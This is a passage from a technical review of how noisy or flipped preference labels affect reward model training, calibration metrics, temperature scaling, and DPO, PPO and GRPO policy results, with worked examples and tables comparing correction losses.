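| Logistic | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| IPO | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Likelihood correction | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Unbiased correction | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| ROPO, λ = 14 | 3.32 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Sigmoid | unbounded | none | none |

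The logistic loss, label smoothing and IPO give margins that differ by a factor of more than four, but after rescaling by a constant, their predictions agree to within about a percentage point. ROPO's loss still exaggerates weak preferences after rescaling. The sigmoid loss can't be rescaled because it has no finite margins.

The two corrections change the relative spacing of rewards because they stretch the reward gaps for clear preferences more than for weak ones. On a dataset of mostly weak preferences, either correction would do little more than rescale the rewards.

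These figures apply when each judgment depends on many labels. If a network memorizes single labels, different losses can produce quite different rewards, and the choice of loss may change the order of responses as well as the gaps between their rewards.

### Calibration against which labels?

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into bins of similar probability and, in each bin, take the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions:

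ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |frequency_b − average prediction_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

If ECE is calculated from the predicted probability of each recorded winner, the outcome is "yes" every time, so only a model that gives every recorded winner a probability of 1 has an ECE of zero. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, avoid this by entering every comparison twice, once in each order, so that half the outcomes are "yes" and half are "no".

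Suppose a test set has 200 comparisons. In 100 of them, as in the running example, error-free annotators would choose the better response 90% of the time. In the other 100, they would do so 60% of the time. At a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded labels favor the better response 74% and 56% of the time, respectively. Three reward models trained on many such labels would score as follows.

| Training loss | Predictions | ECE on recorded labels | ECE on clean labels |
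|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.74 and 0.56 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.64 and 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Either correction, α = 0.2 | 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The ordinary model appears perfectly calibrated on the recorded labels but is underconfident about the clean ones. A correction that works exactly as intended makes the model appear badly overconfident on the recorded labels. Developers usually test on held-out labels with the same kinds of error, so a successful correction would tend to worsen both the calibration score and the ordinary log-loss.

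Label smoothing does worse than the logistic loss on both sets of labels here, but that would change if the reward model had overfitted. Suppose a model that has memorized its training labels predicts 0.99 for the response it favors in new comparisons, but is right only 75% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.24. Smoothing that lowered those predictions to 0.80 would cut the ECE to 0.05, even if the model got the same comparisons right.

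A low ECE also doesn't mean that a model is useful. Shen and colleagues point out that always predicting 0.5 gives an ECE of zero when every comparison appears in both orders. Papers should therefore report calibration together with accuracy, or with a measure such as squared error that also penalizes uninformative predictions.

### Temperature scaling as the control

Temperature scaling, which Müller and colleagues compared with smoothing, divides every margin by a constant T. Developers choose the T that best fits held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), which credits the method to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, notes that fitting one parameter takes few examples and that dividing by a positive number can't reorder the options. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

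If a loss improves calibration only as much as temperature scaling does, it has only changed the reward scale. In the example with 200 comparisons, fitting the temperature T on clean labels by log-loss cuts ECE on those labels from 0.10 to 0.013 for the ordinary model and from 0.16 to 0.017 for the smoothed model. This nearly closes the gap of 0.06 between the two models and removes most of the advantage that the corrections had over both. For the overconfident model that predicts 0.99, dividing its rewards by 4.2 would remove the error completely, whereas smoothing left some of it. Müller and colleagues' results on images and translation fit this pattern.

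The control should use the same information as the method it is competing with. If only noisy held-out labels are available, fitting T in the usual way calibrates the model to the noise. But developers who know the flip rate well enough to correct the training loss can also use it when fitting T, by choosing the T that minimizes

−log(α + (1 − 2α)σ(z/T))

on held-out comparisons. This is likelihood correction with one parameter to learn instead of billions, so there is little risk of memorizing flipped labels.

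One temperature can't correct for flip rates that differ between kinds of comparison. In the earlier example, annotators flip 5% of labels on short responses and 35% on long ones, and the ordinary margins are 1.82 and 0.49 when both should be 2.20. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fits a separate temperature for each group of items. Here, the temperatures would be 0.83 for short responses and 0.22 for long ones. Methods that set labels or weights for each pair should have to outperform this per-group control.

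Isotonic regression is even more flexible because it can fit any non-decreasing curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies reward models that score steps of reasoning, uses it as a baseline alongside temperature scaling. When labels are flipped at random, comparisons with higher clean probabilities still have higher recorded frequencies. So if the model accurately learns a separate margin for each kind of comparison, a non-decreasing curve fitted on clean labels can completely undo the effect of the flips, including the extra shrinkage of clear preferences.

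An isotonic regression curve gives probabilities for pairs, but training a policy requires rewards for single responses. With such rewards, the margin between responses A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C. Only multiplying every margin by the same constant is guaranteed to preserve this. A developer who wants accurate probabilities can therefore use isotonic regression without changing the training loss, while a corrected loss is more useful for getting better-spaced rewards.

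### Length and direction in a simulated reward model

Luo and colleagues' simulations separate scale from everything else better than any other experiment on these losses. In their linear reward model, the length of the weight vector sets the reward scale, and its direction determines every ranking and the relative size of every margin. Scale therefore affects the relative error but not the angle error, which is given here in radians.

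The table averages over flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each rate has 12 settings, which combine 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, 10 or 50 features, and true margins with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2.5. Each setting has 100 runs. The last two columns are for skewed features, with flips concentrated on comparisons that have high values of an irrelevant feature.

| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Angle, feature-dependent flips |
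|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss, clean labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| Logistic loss | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Label smoothing | 0.674 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.703 | 0.590 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Likelihood correction | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |

Under random flips, unbiased correction cuts the relative error from 0.632 to 0.406 by correcting the vector's length. It does not change the vector's direction, so the angle stays at 0.383 radians, or about 22 degrees. Smoothing makes the length less accurate.

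Rescaling the ordinary fit would probably have done at least as well as either correction. If the learned vector is at an angle a to the true one, the best rescaling reduces the relative error to sin a. With an average angle of 0.383 radians, the average error would be at most 0.374, below the 0.406 of unbiased correction and the 0.385 of likelihood correction. Finding the best scale factor exactly would require knowing the true weights, and a temperature chosen by log-loss might miss it slightly. But Luo and colleagues could have fitted a temperature on the clean validation labels they used for tuning, and they didn't include that control.

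Theory predicts this result for random flips, which shorten the weight vector without changing its direction. In these simulations the features are Gaussian and spread evenly around the true direction. The recorded label depends on the features only through the true margin, because random flips don't depend on the features. For a weight vector of any length that points in the true direction, the errors also depend only on the true margin. At any given margin, the feature components perpendicular to the true direction are as likely to be positive as negative, so the average gradient can change only the vector's length. Because the logistic loss is convex, its minimum therefore lies along the true direction.

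This result holds on average, but the angle still grew from 0.150 with clean labels to 0.383 with noisy ones, because label noise makes the estimated direction vary more from one dataset to the next.

Flips that depend on features don't always change the vector's direction either. When Luo and colleagues tied flips to an irrelevant feature but kept the features Gaussian, the methods behaved as they had under random flips. For every comparison with a high value of the irrelevant feature where A is better, there is a matching one where B is better, so the errors cancel. With skewed features they no longer cancel, and the angle of the ordinary fit rose to 0.591 radians (34 degrees). Likelihood correction reduced the angle only slightly, and unbiased correction didn't reduce it. Such skew may be unusual, because if the two responses are in random order, the difference between them on any feature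 is distributed symmetrically around zero.

The corrections differ most when annotators make mistakes on easy comparisons. In the simulations that flipped only clear preferences, likelihood correction cut the angle error by 38%, while unbiased correction only reduced it from 0.150 to 0.147. No temperature could have matched likelihood correction, because dividing a vector by a positive constant doesn't change its direction. These simulations are the best evidence that a correction can do more than rescale rewards, but they support this only for likelihood correction.

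### Measurements on trained reward models

Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets and trained explicit reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on them, using the ordinary loss. They conclude that the reward models tolerate flip rates up to 30% or 40% well. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons. The low end of that range could still mean a poor model, because 79% of an accuracy of 65% would be 51%, barely better than guessing.

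Predicted probabilities on RewardBench moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, consistent with the theory of random flips, but calibration improved. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% of the labels flipped.

Randomly flipping labels can't have taught the model more about people's preferences. The original model was probably overconfident on RewardBench, whose comparisons come from elsewhere, and the flips reduced its margins by about the right amount. A temperature above 1 would have reduced them without corrupting any labels. Since random flips can halve the ECE, a reduction of that size isn't evidence that a loss corrects label errors. This matters for studies that report a lower ECE for label smoothing, because smoothing has the same effect on average as adding flips.

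Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, come closer to a proper control, although they did not flip any labels and measured reward size and accuracy instead of calibration. They trained 60 explicit reward models on about 100,000 comparisons, using five training objectives with hard labels and three kinds of soft targets. Their uniform targets are close to label smoothing with α = 0.04, apart from small differences between data sources. With the Bradley–Terry loss, uniform targets shrank the average margin on held-out comparisons to 83% of the hard-label average and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

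They also tried soft targets that varied from pair to pair but had the same average. The margins kept 90% of their size when each pair had its own target, and 82% when the team shuffled the same targets among the pairs. In both cases, accuracy (how often the reward model picked the preferred response) again changed by less than 0.1 points. Matching targets to pairs affected the size of the margins but had almost no effect on accuracy.

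Accuracy can miss changes in the spacing between rewards, so Lin and colleagues also measured how much rewards changed after superficial edits, such as truncating a response, adding a phrase of agreement or changing the formatting. They compared each model with a hard-label model whose rewards they had multiplied by a constant to give it the same average margin. For APLOT, an objective that adapts the margin to each pair, uniform targets reduced these changes more than rescaling did, by an extra 3% of the average hard-label margin for general edits and 2% for formatting. Soft targets can therefore have an effect beyond rescaling, though in this case it was small and came with a specialized objective.

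Other recent measurements don't isolate the effect of the loss, because they compare finished models that differ in much more than their training loss. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) computed the ECE of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each model has to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the rankings by calibration and accuracy didn't match exactly. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small error in mathematics can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is less informative about correctness there.

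*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The paper reports an ECE of 10.6% on RewardBench, or 5.2% with extra training on labels of absolute quality, compared with 26.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B, the general language model from which the reward model was trained. Qwen's accuracy was also much lower, at 70%, compared with 81% and 91% for the two versions of the reward model. The improvement in ECE could come from the training data, the rating scale or just an overall change in confidence. Testing a temperature-scaled version of each model would have helped to separate these explanations.

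No published experiment appears to have trained language-model reward models on flipped comparisons with these losses and tested their calibration on clean labels against a temperature-scaled logistic model. Shen and colleagues added flips but used only the ordinary loss, while Lin and colleagues compared soft targets with rescaled rewards but added no flips. Making Lin and colleagues' comparison with flipped labels would take fairly little compute, because it needs no reinforcement learning and fitting a temperature adds almost nothing. The experiment should include flips on clear preferences as well as random ones, since random flips leave a correction little to fix besides the reward scale.

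## What happens to the trained policy

Developers mostly train reward models so that they can train policies with them, so the finished policy's behavior matters more than the reward model's calibration or accuracy. That behavior is also harder to interpret. A loss can improve a policy by helping the reward model rank more responses correctly, or just by letting the policy move further from its reference model in the same number of steps.

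### Movie reviews with an explicit reward model

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most direct test of a corrected reward model. A GPT-2 policy completes a movie review from its first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier scores how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and this score serves as the true reward. The team had the starting policy write four reviews for each opening and labeled pairs of them by the classifier's scores. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores and flipped 40% of the labels at random. They then trained one reward model with each loss on 10,000 comparisons and trained a policy against each model with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

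| Reward model trained with | Average true reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Unbiased correction, 40% flipped | 0.94 | 0.23 |

The standard deviations measure the spread between individual reviews, not between training runs. They are about as large as they can be for these averages on a scale from 0 to 1, so nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1. Each average is therefore roughly the share of reviews that were positive.

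The table gives one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the team repeated the training. The DPO runs in the same paper suggest that they could change a lot. A policy trained with ordinary DPO on the flipped labels averaged 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. Both gains in the table, 0.09 for smoothing and 0.16 for unbiased correction, are smaller than the 0.21 drop between 200 and 400 steps. Unbiased correction kept its lead when the team sampled reviews at other temperatures, but those reviews came from the same trained policies, so they don't show whether the lead would hold if the training were repeated.

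Reward scale alone doesn't easily explain the ranking. The classifier determines every clean label here, so a reward model that pools many labels at a flip rate of 0.4 would learn a margin of 0.41 with the ordinary loss. The margin would be 0.08 with smoothing at α = 0.4, and it would grow without limit with unbiased correction. Smoothing should therefore have finished last if larger rewards led to better policies, and unbiased correction should have finished last if smaller rewards did. Since neither happened, either the losses changed something other than scale or part of the ranking is luck.

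The GRAM experiments also favored smoothing, even with standardized rewards. Two small experiments therefore suggest that smoothing an explicit reward model can help the policy, but neither includes a measure of variation between runs.

### Steadier runs without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from PPO to see how different reward models would then affect the policy. They compared an ordinary reward model with four others, all trained on HH-RLHF. One added only the adaptive margin. The other three changed the labels that the ten graders disputed. One reversed them, one reversed them and added the margin, and one smoothed them and added the margin.

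With the ordinary and margin-only reward models, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply late in training and fluctuated, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, became erratic. With the three reward models whose training changed the disputed labels, KL grew roughly linearly.

Smaller rewards could explain this stability by slowing training, so that a run ends before the policy reaches the unstable stretch. Without a KL penalty, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best, because the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. Wang and colleagues don't compare their reward models' scores directly because the score ranges differ. But smaller rewards can't explain the stability if the PPO code standardizes rewards or advantages.

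There is also an indirect reason to doubt that reward scale determines whether PPO is stable. Reversing disputed labels removes contradictions from the data, which should make the learned margins larger, and the adaptive margin also pushes clear pairs further apart. The model that combined the two methods therefore probably had larger rewards than the ordinary model, yet its run was steady. Rerunning PPO with the ordinary model's rewards multiplied by a few different constants would test this directly.

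GPT-4-turbo then compared the policies' responses. On aggressive prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, all four altered reward models led to clearly more harmless responses than the ordinary one. The gains in helpfulness were smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels on harmful prompts may be noisier, and that the two goals may conflict. The helpfulness test used only 100 prompts, so a win rate would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and a modest gain would be hard to detect.

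The margin-only model's policy became more harmless even though its KL curve was as unstable as the ordinary model's, so the improvement in harmlessness did not depend on stable training.

### Policies trained directly on comparisons

On movie reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO, the unbiased correction, did as well as DPO trained on clean labels. Its average reward was 0.99 at every checkpoint from step 200 onwards. Smoothing finished below ordinary DPO, although it ranked above the ordinary loss with an explicit reward model. The task suits the correction unusually well because none of its clean preferences is weak, so a loss that drives every margin towards infinity exaggerates them little.

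They also trained policies on HH-RLHF without adding any label flips. For label smoothing, they reused the α of 0.1 that had worked best for robust DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Policy and judge | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, judged by Llama-2-13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

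Robust DPO's advantage vanished in the experiments of Nishimori and colleagues. They trained a Llama-3.2 policy with three billion parameters for one pass over 20,000 comparisons and gave smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was more helpful than a reference response. These are the win rates in percent:

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% |
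|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Smoothing | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

When 40% of the comparisons are flipped, the two methods that use the flip rate score within about a point of DPO. The sigmoid loss, which doesn't need the flip rate, gains 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback.

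With no flips, the first three rows use the same loss, so the differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between them roughly show the measurement noise. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the ten random seeds the team averaged over varied the sampling of responses but not the training.

It is also unclear what the robust DPO row tested. The paper's appendix prints that loss with a minus sign in front of both log terms, but in the unbiased correction the two terms have opposite signs. As printed, the formula is label smoothing multiplied by a constant. This may be only a misprint, since the paper also misprints the smoothing formula by swapping its two weights. With no flipped labels, that formula would have trained the policy to prefer the rejected responses, which the 84.3% win rate rules out.

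Luo and colleagues provide the most careful comparison, with three training runs for each method and flip rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to judge its responses to 2,000 prompts. The baseline was always a policy trained with DPO on clean labels for two passes, so a score of 50 means the policy is as good as clean-label DPO. Smoothing and robust DPO again received the true flip rate.

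| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average of 10–30% | Same average after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| Smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 29.3 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 30.4 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 39.2 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 39.3 |

Robust DPO recovered part of the performance lost to flipped labels, and label smoothing made performance worse. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, which treat each pair separately, lost no performance as the flip rate rose. The researchers developed RW-DPO themselves and chose its main setting on one of the runs at a 20% flip rate, but PLC-DPO did equally well with the settings its developers released.

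PLC-DPO's success is puzzling because its correction did not single out the flipped labels. It gave reversed labels about as much total weight as smoothing does at α = 0.1, yet at a 10% flip rate PLC-DPO scored 53.7 and smoothing scored 43.9. The benefit must depend on how that weight varies with the margin.

### Why smoothing might hold DPO back

Label smoothing did better than the ordinary loss in the movie-review test, which used an explicit reward model, but did the same or worse in the DPO tests. One possible reason is that the margin plays a different role in the two settings.

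In DPO, the margin measures how far the policy has moved from its reference model, so any loss that keeps margins small also limits how much the policy can learn. An explicit reward model with small margins can still rank responses well, and developers choose afterwards how hard to optimize against it.

The limit can be severe. The table shows how far each loss would move the log-odds of a pair that has many labels and a clean probability of 0.90, when β = 0.1 and the assumed flip rate matches the actual one.

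| Flip rate | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 22.0 |

At a flip rate of 0.4, DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by 25, while smoothing less than doubles them. Smoothing would need a β about one fifth as large to move the policy as far as DPO does.

Three observations fit this hypothesis. The first is that, on movie reviews, the average reward under smoothing stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from step 200 to step 1,000, as it would have if the policy had reached its limit early and stayed there.

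The three losses in Luo and colleagues' experiment should behave alike at first, because they all push the policy in the same direction when the margin is zero. After one pass, their average scores were within 1.1 points of each other. After two passes, which gave the margins time to grow, the scores were up to 8.5 points apart and followed the order of the margins each loss allows.

In the same experiment, policies trained with smoothing ranked 66.2% of clean held-out comparisons correctly on average after two passes, compared with 65.2% for DPO, 64.6% for robust DPO, 63.0% for RW-DPO and 62.4% for PLC-DPO. This is almost exactly the reverse of the order by win rate. Smoothing apparently led the policy to rank the responses in the dataset best but changed what it writes the least. For an explicit reward model, the better ranking would be the useful result.

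If the hypothesis is right, choosing a new β for each loss should close the gap. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) did this in one setting in *The Paradox of Preference*. They trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 human comparisons with 5% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to the MT-Bench test questions from 1 to 10. At β = 0.1, DPO scored 6.76 and smoothing 6.56. When the researchers chose β for each loss from 11 values, the scores were 7.08 and 7.06. This closed nearly the whole gap, and changing β improved both scores by more than switching losses did.

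This is encouraging but weak evidence. A flip rate of 5% is mild, and benchmark scores barely changed with the quality of these labels. At β = 0.1, DPO scored 6.72 with clean labels and 6.70 with half of them flipped, which makes the labels uninformative. On UltraFeedback, where flips did hurt DPO, smoothing was worse at all four flip rates from 5% to 75%, but Devanathan and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in those tests.

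The hypothesis also has problems. The best policy depends on rewards only through r/β, so reinforcement learning with the same β should restrict a smoothed reward model's policy just as much. For the two settings to differ, PPO must have standardized the rewards or stopped well short of the best policy. Luo and colleagues also used β = 0.01, which raises the limits tenfold. At a flip rate of 0.3, smoothing would then allow a change of 26 in the log-odds, and two passes of training may not have reached that limit. There may also be no difference to explain, because smoothing's advantage in the first setting was measured in very few runs.

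### Gains that appear without added flips

The sigmoid loss and the per-pair methods have the best results in these experiments, but they also beat DPO when no labels are flipped. In Nishimori and colleagues' table, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 1.3 points on HH-RLHF and 3.0 on UltraFeedback without any flips, which is more than half of its lead when 40% of labels are flipped.

These losses may outperform DPO even without added flips because they move the policy further in the time available. The usual explanation is that the original datasets already contain errors, but the results after one pass favor the first explanation. With no added flips, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO scored 48.5 and 48.8 against DPO's 37.8, a lead of about 11 points. At 30% flips the lead was only 5 or 6 points, although a method that works by handling errors should gain more when there are more errors.

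After two passes, however, the lead over DPO is 3 or 4 points with no flips and about 20 points at a flip rate of 30%. This is the strongest evidence from any DPO experiment here that changing the loss protects a policy from flipped labels, although it comes from a single model and dataset.

The DPO policies in that experiment were still improving when training stopped. One pass over clean labels gave a score of 37.8, while two passes over labels with 20% flipped gave 41.7, so a second pass helped more than removing the flipped labels. When training stops this early, a loss that changes the policy faster looks more robust. Nishimori and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for every loss, and Luo and colleagues fixed it at 0.01. A fairer test would choose β and the length of training separately for each loss, including DPO, and compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the reference model.

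Models also did the judging in all of these chatbot experiments. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, and Nishimori and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so their UltraFeedback scores partly measure how well a policy learns one model family's preferences. The added label flips were all random, which is the easiest case for both the sigmoid loss and the per-pair methods.

### Correcting the reward during reinforcement learning

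Noise can also enter after the comparisons are finished, when a reward model misjudges the responses that a policy writes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply the unbiased correction at this stage. They work with tasks that have a right answer, so the true reward is 1 or 0. The reward model accepts some wrong answers, at a false positive rate ρ₊, and rejects some right ones, at a false negative rate ρ₋. The corrected reward is

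(observed reward − ρ₊) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

and its average over the errors equals the true reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A variant called Dr. GRPO only subtracts the average from each reward. The subtraction cancels ρ₊, so if the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction only multiplies the learning signal by 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). Dividing the KL coefficient by this factor and multiplying the learning rate by it would have the same effect.

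The team estimated the rates on a fifth of the training problems, using the correct answers and copies with some numbers changed. They then used Dr. GRPO to train two small policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy | Reward model | Signal multiplied by | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 1.7 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
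| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 1.7 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 72.6 | 74.9 |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

A control with artificial errors suggests that much of these gains came from the correction making the signal larger. Llama-3.2-1B solved 65.7% of the problems when trained with perfect rewards. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, it solved 59.8% without the correction and 71.0% with it. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularizes training, which would explain how the model could do better with noisy rewards than with perfect ones. A simpler explanation is that the original KL coefficient was too high for this model. The correction multiplied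 the signal by 1.43, and multiplying the perfect rewards by 1.43 might have helped just as much.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the correction completely. The team therefore divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without errors. This also changes the weight of prompts relative to one another. With the Llama-3.1-8B reward model, it would multiply the signal by about 2.2 on problems the policy solves half the time and by 3.5 on those it solves 90% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with that reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with AceMath-7B.

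They also ran the correction with the usual standard deviation and got 72.8% and 73.1%. Their algebra shows that this version gives the policy exactly the same signal as no correction, so the differences from no correction, −3.7 and +0.8 points, should be chance variation between runs. They instead read the lower result as a sign that correcting the average alone does harm. Gains of two or three points are within the range of that variation. The 6.7-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, though a lower KL coefficient might also have produced it.
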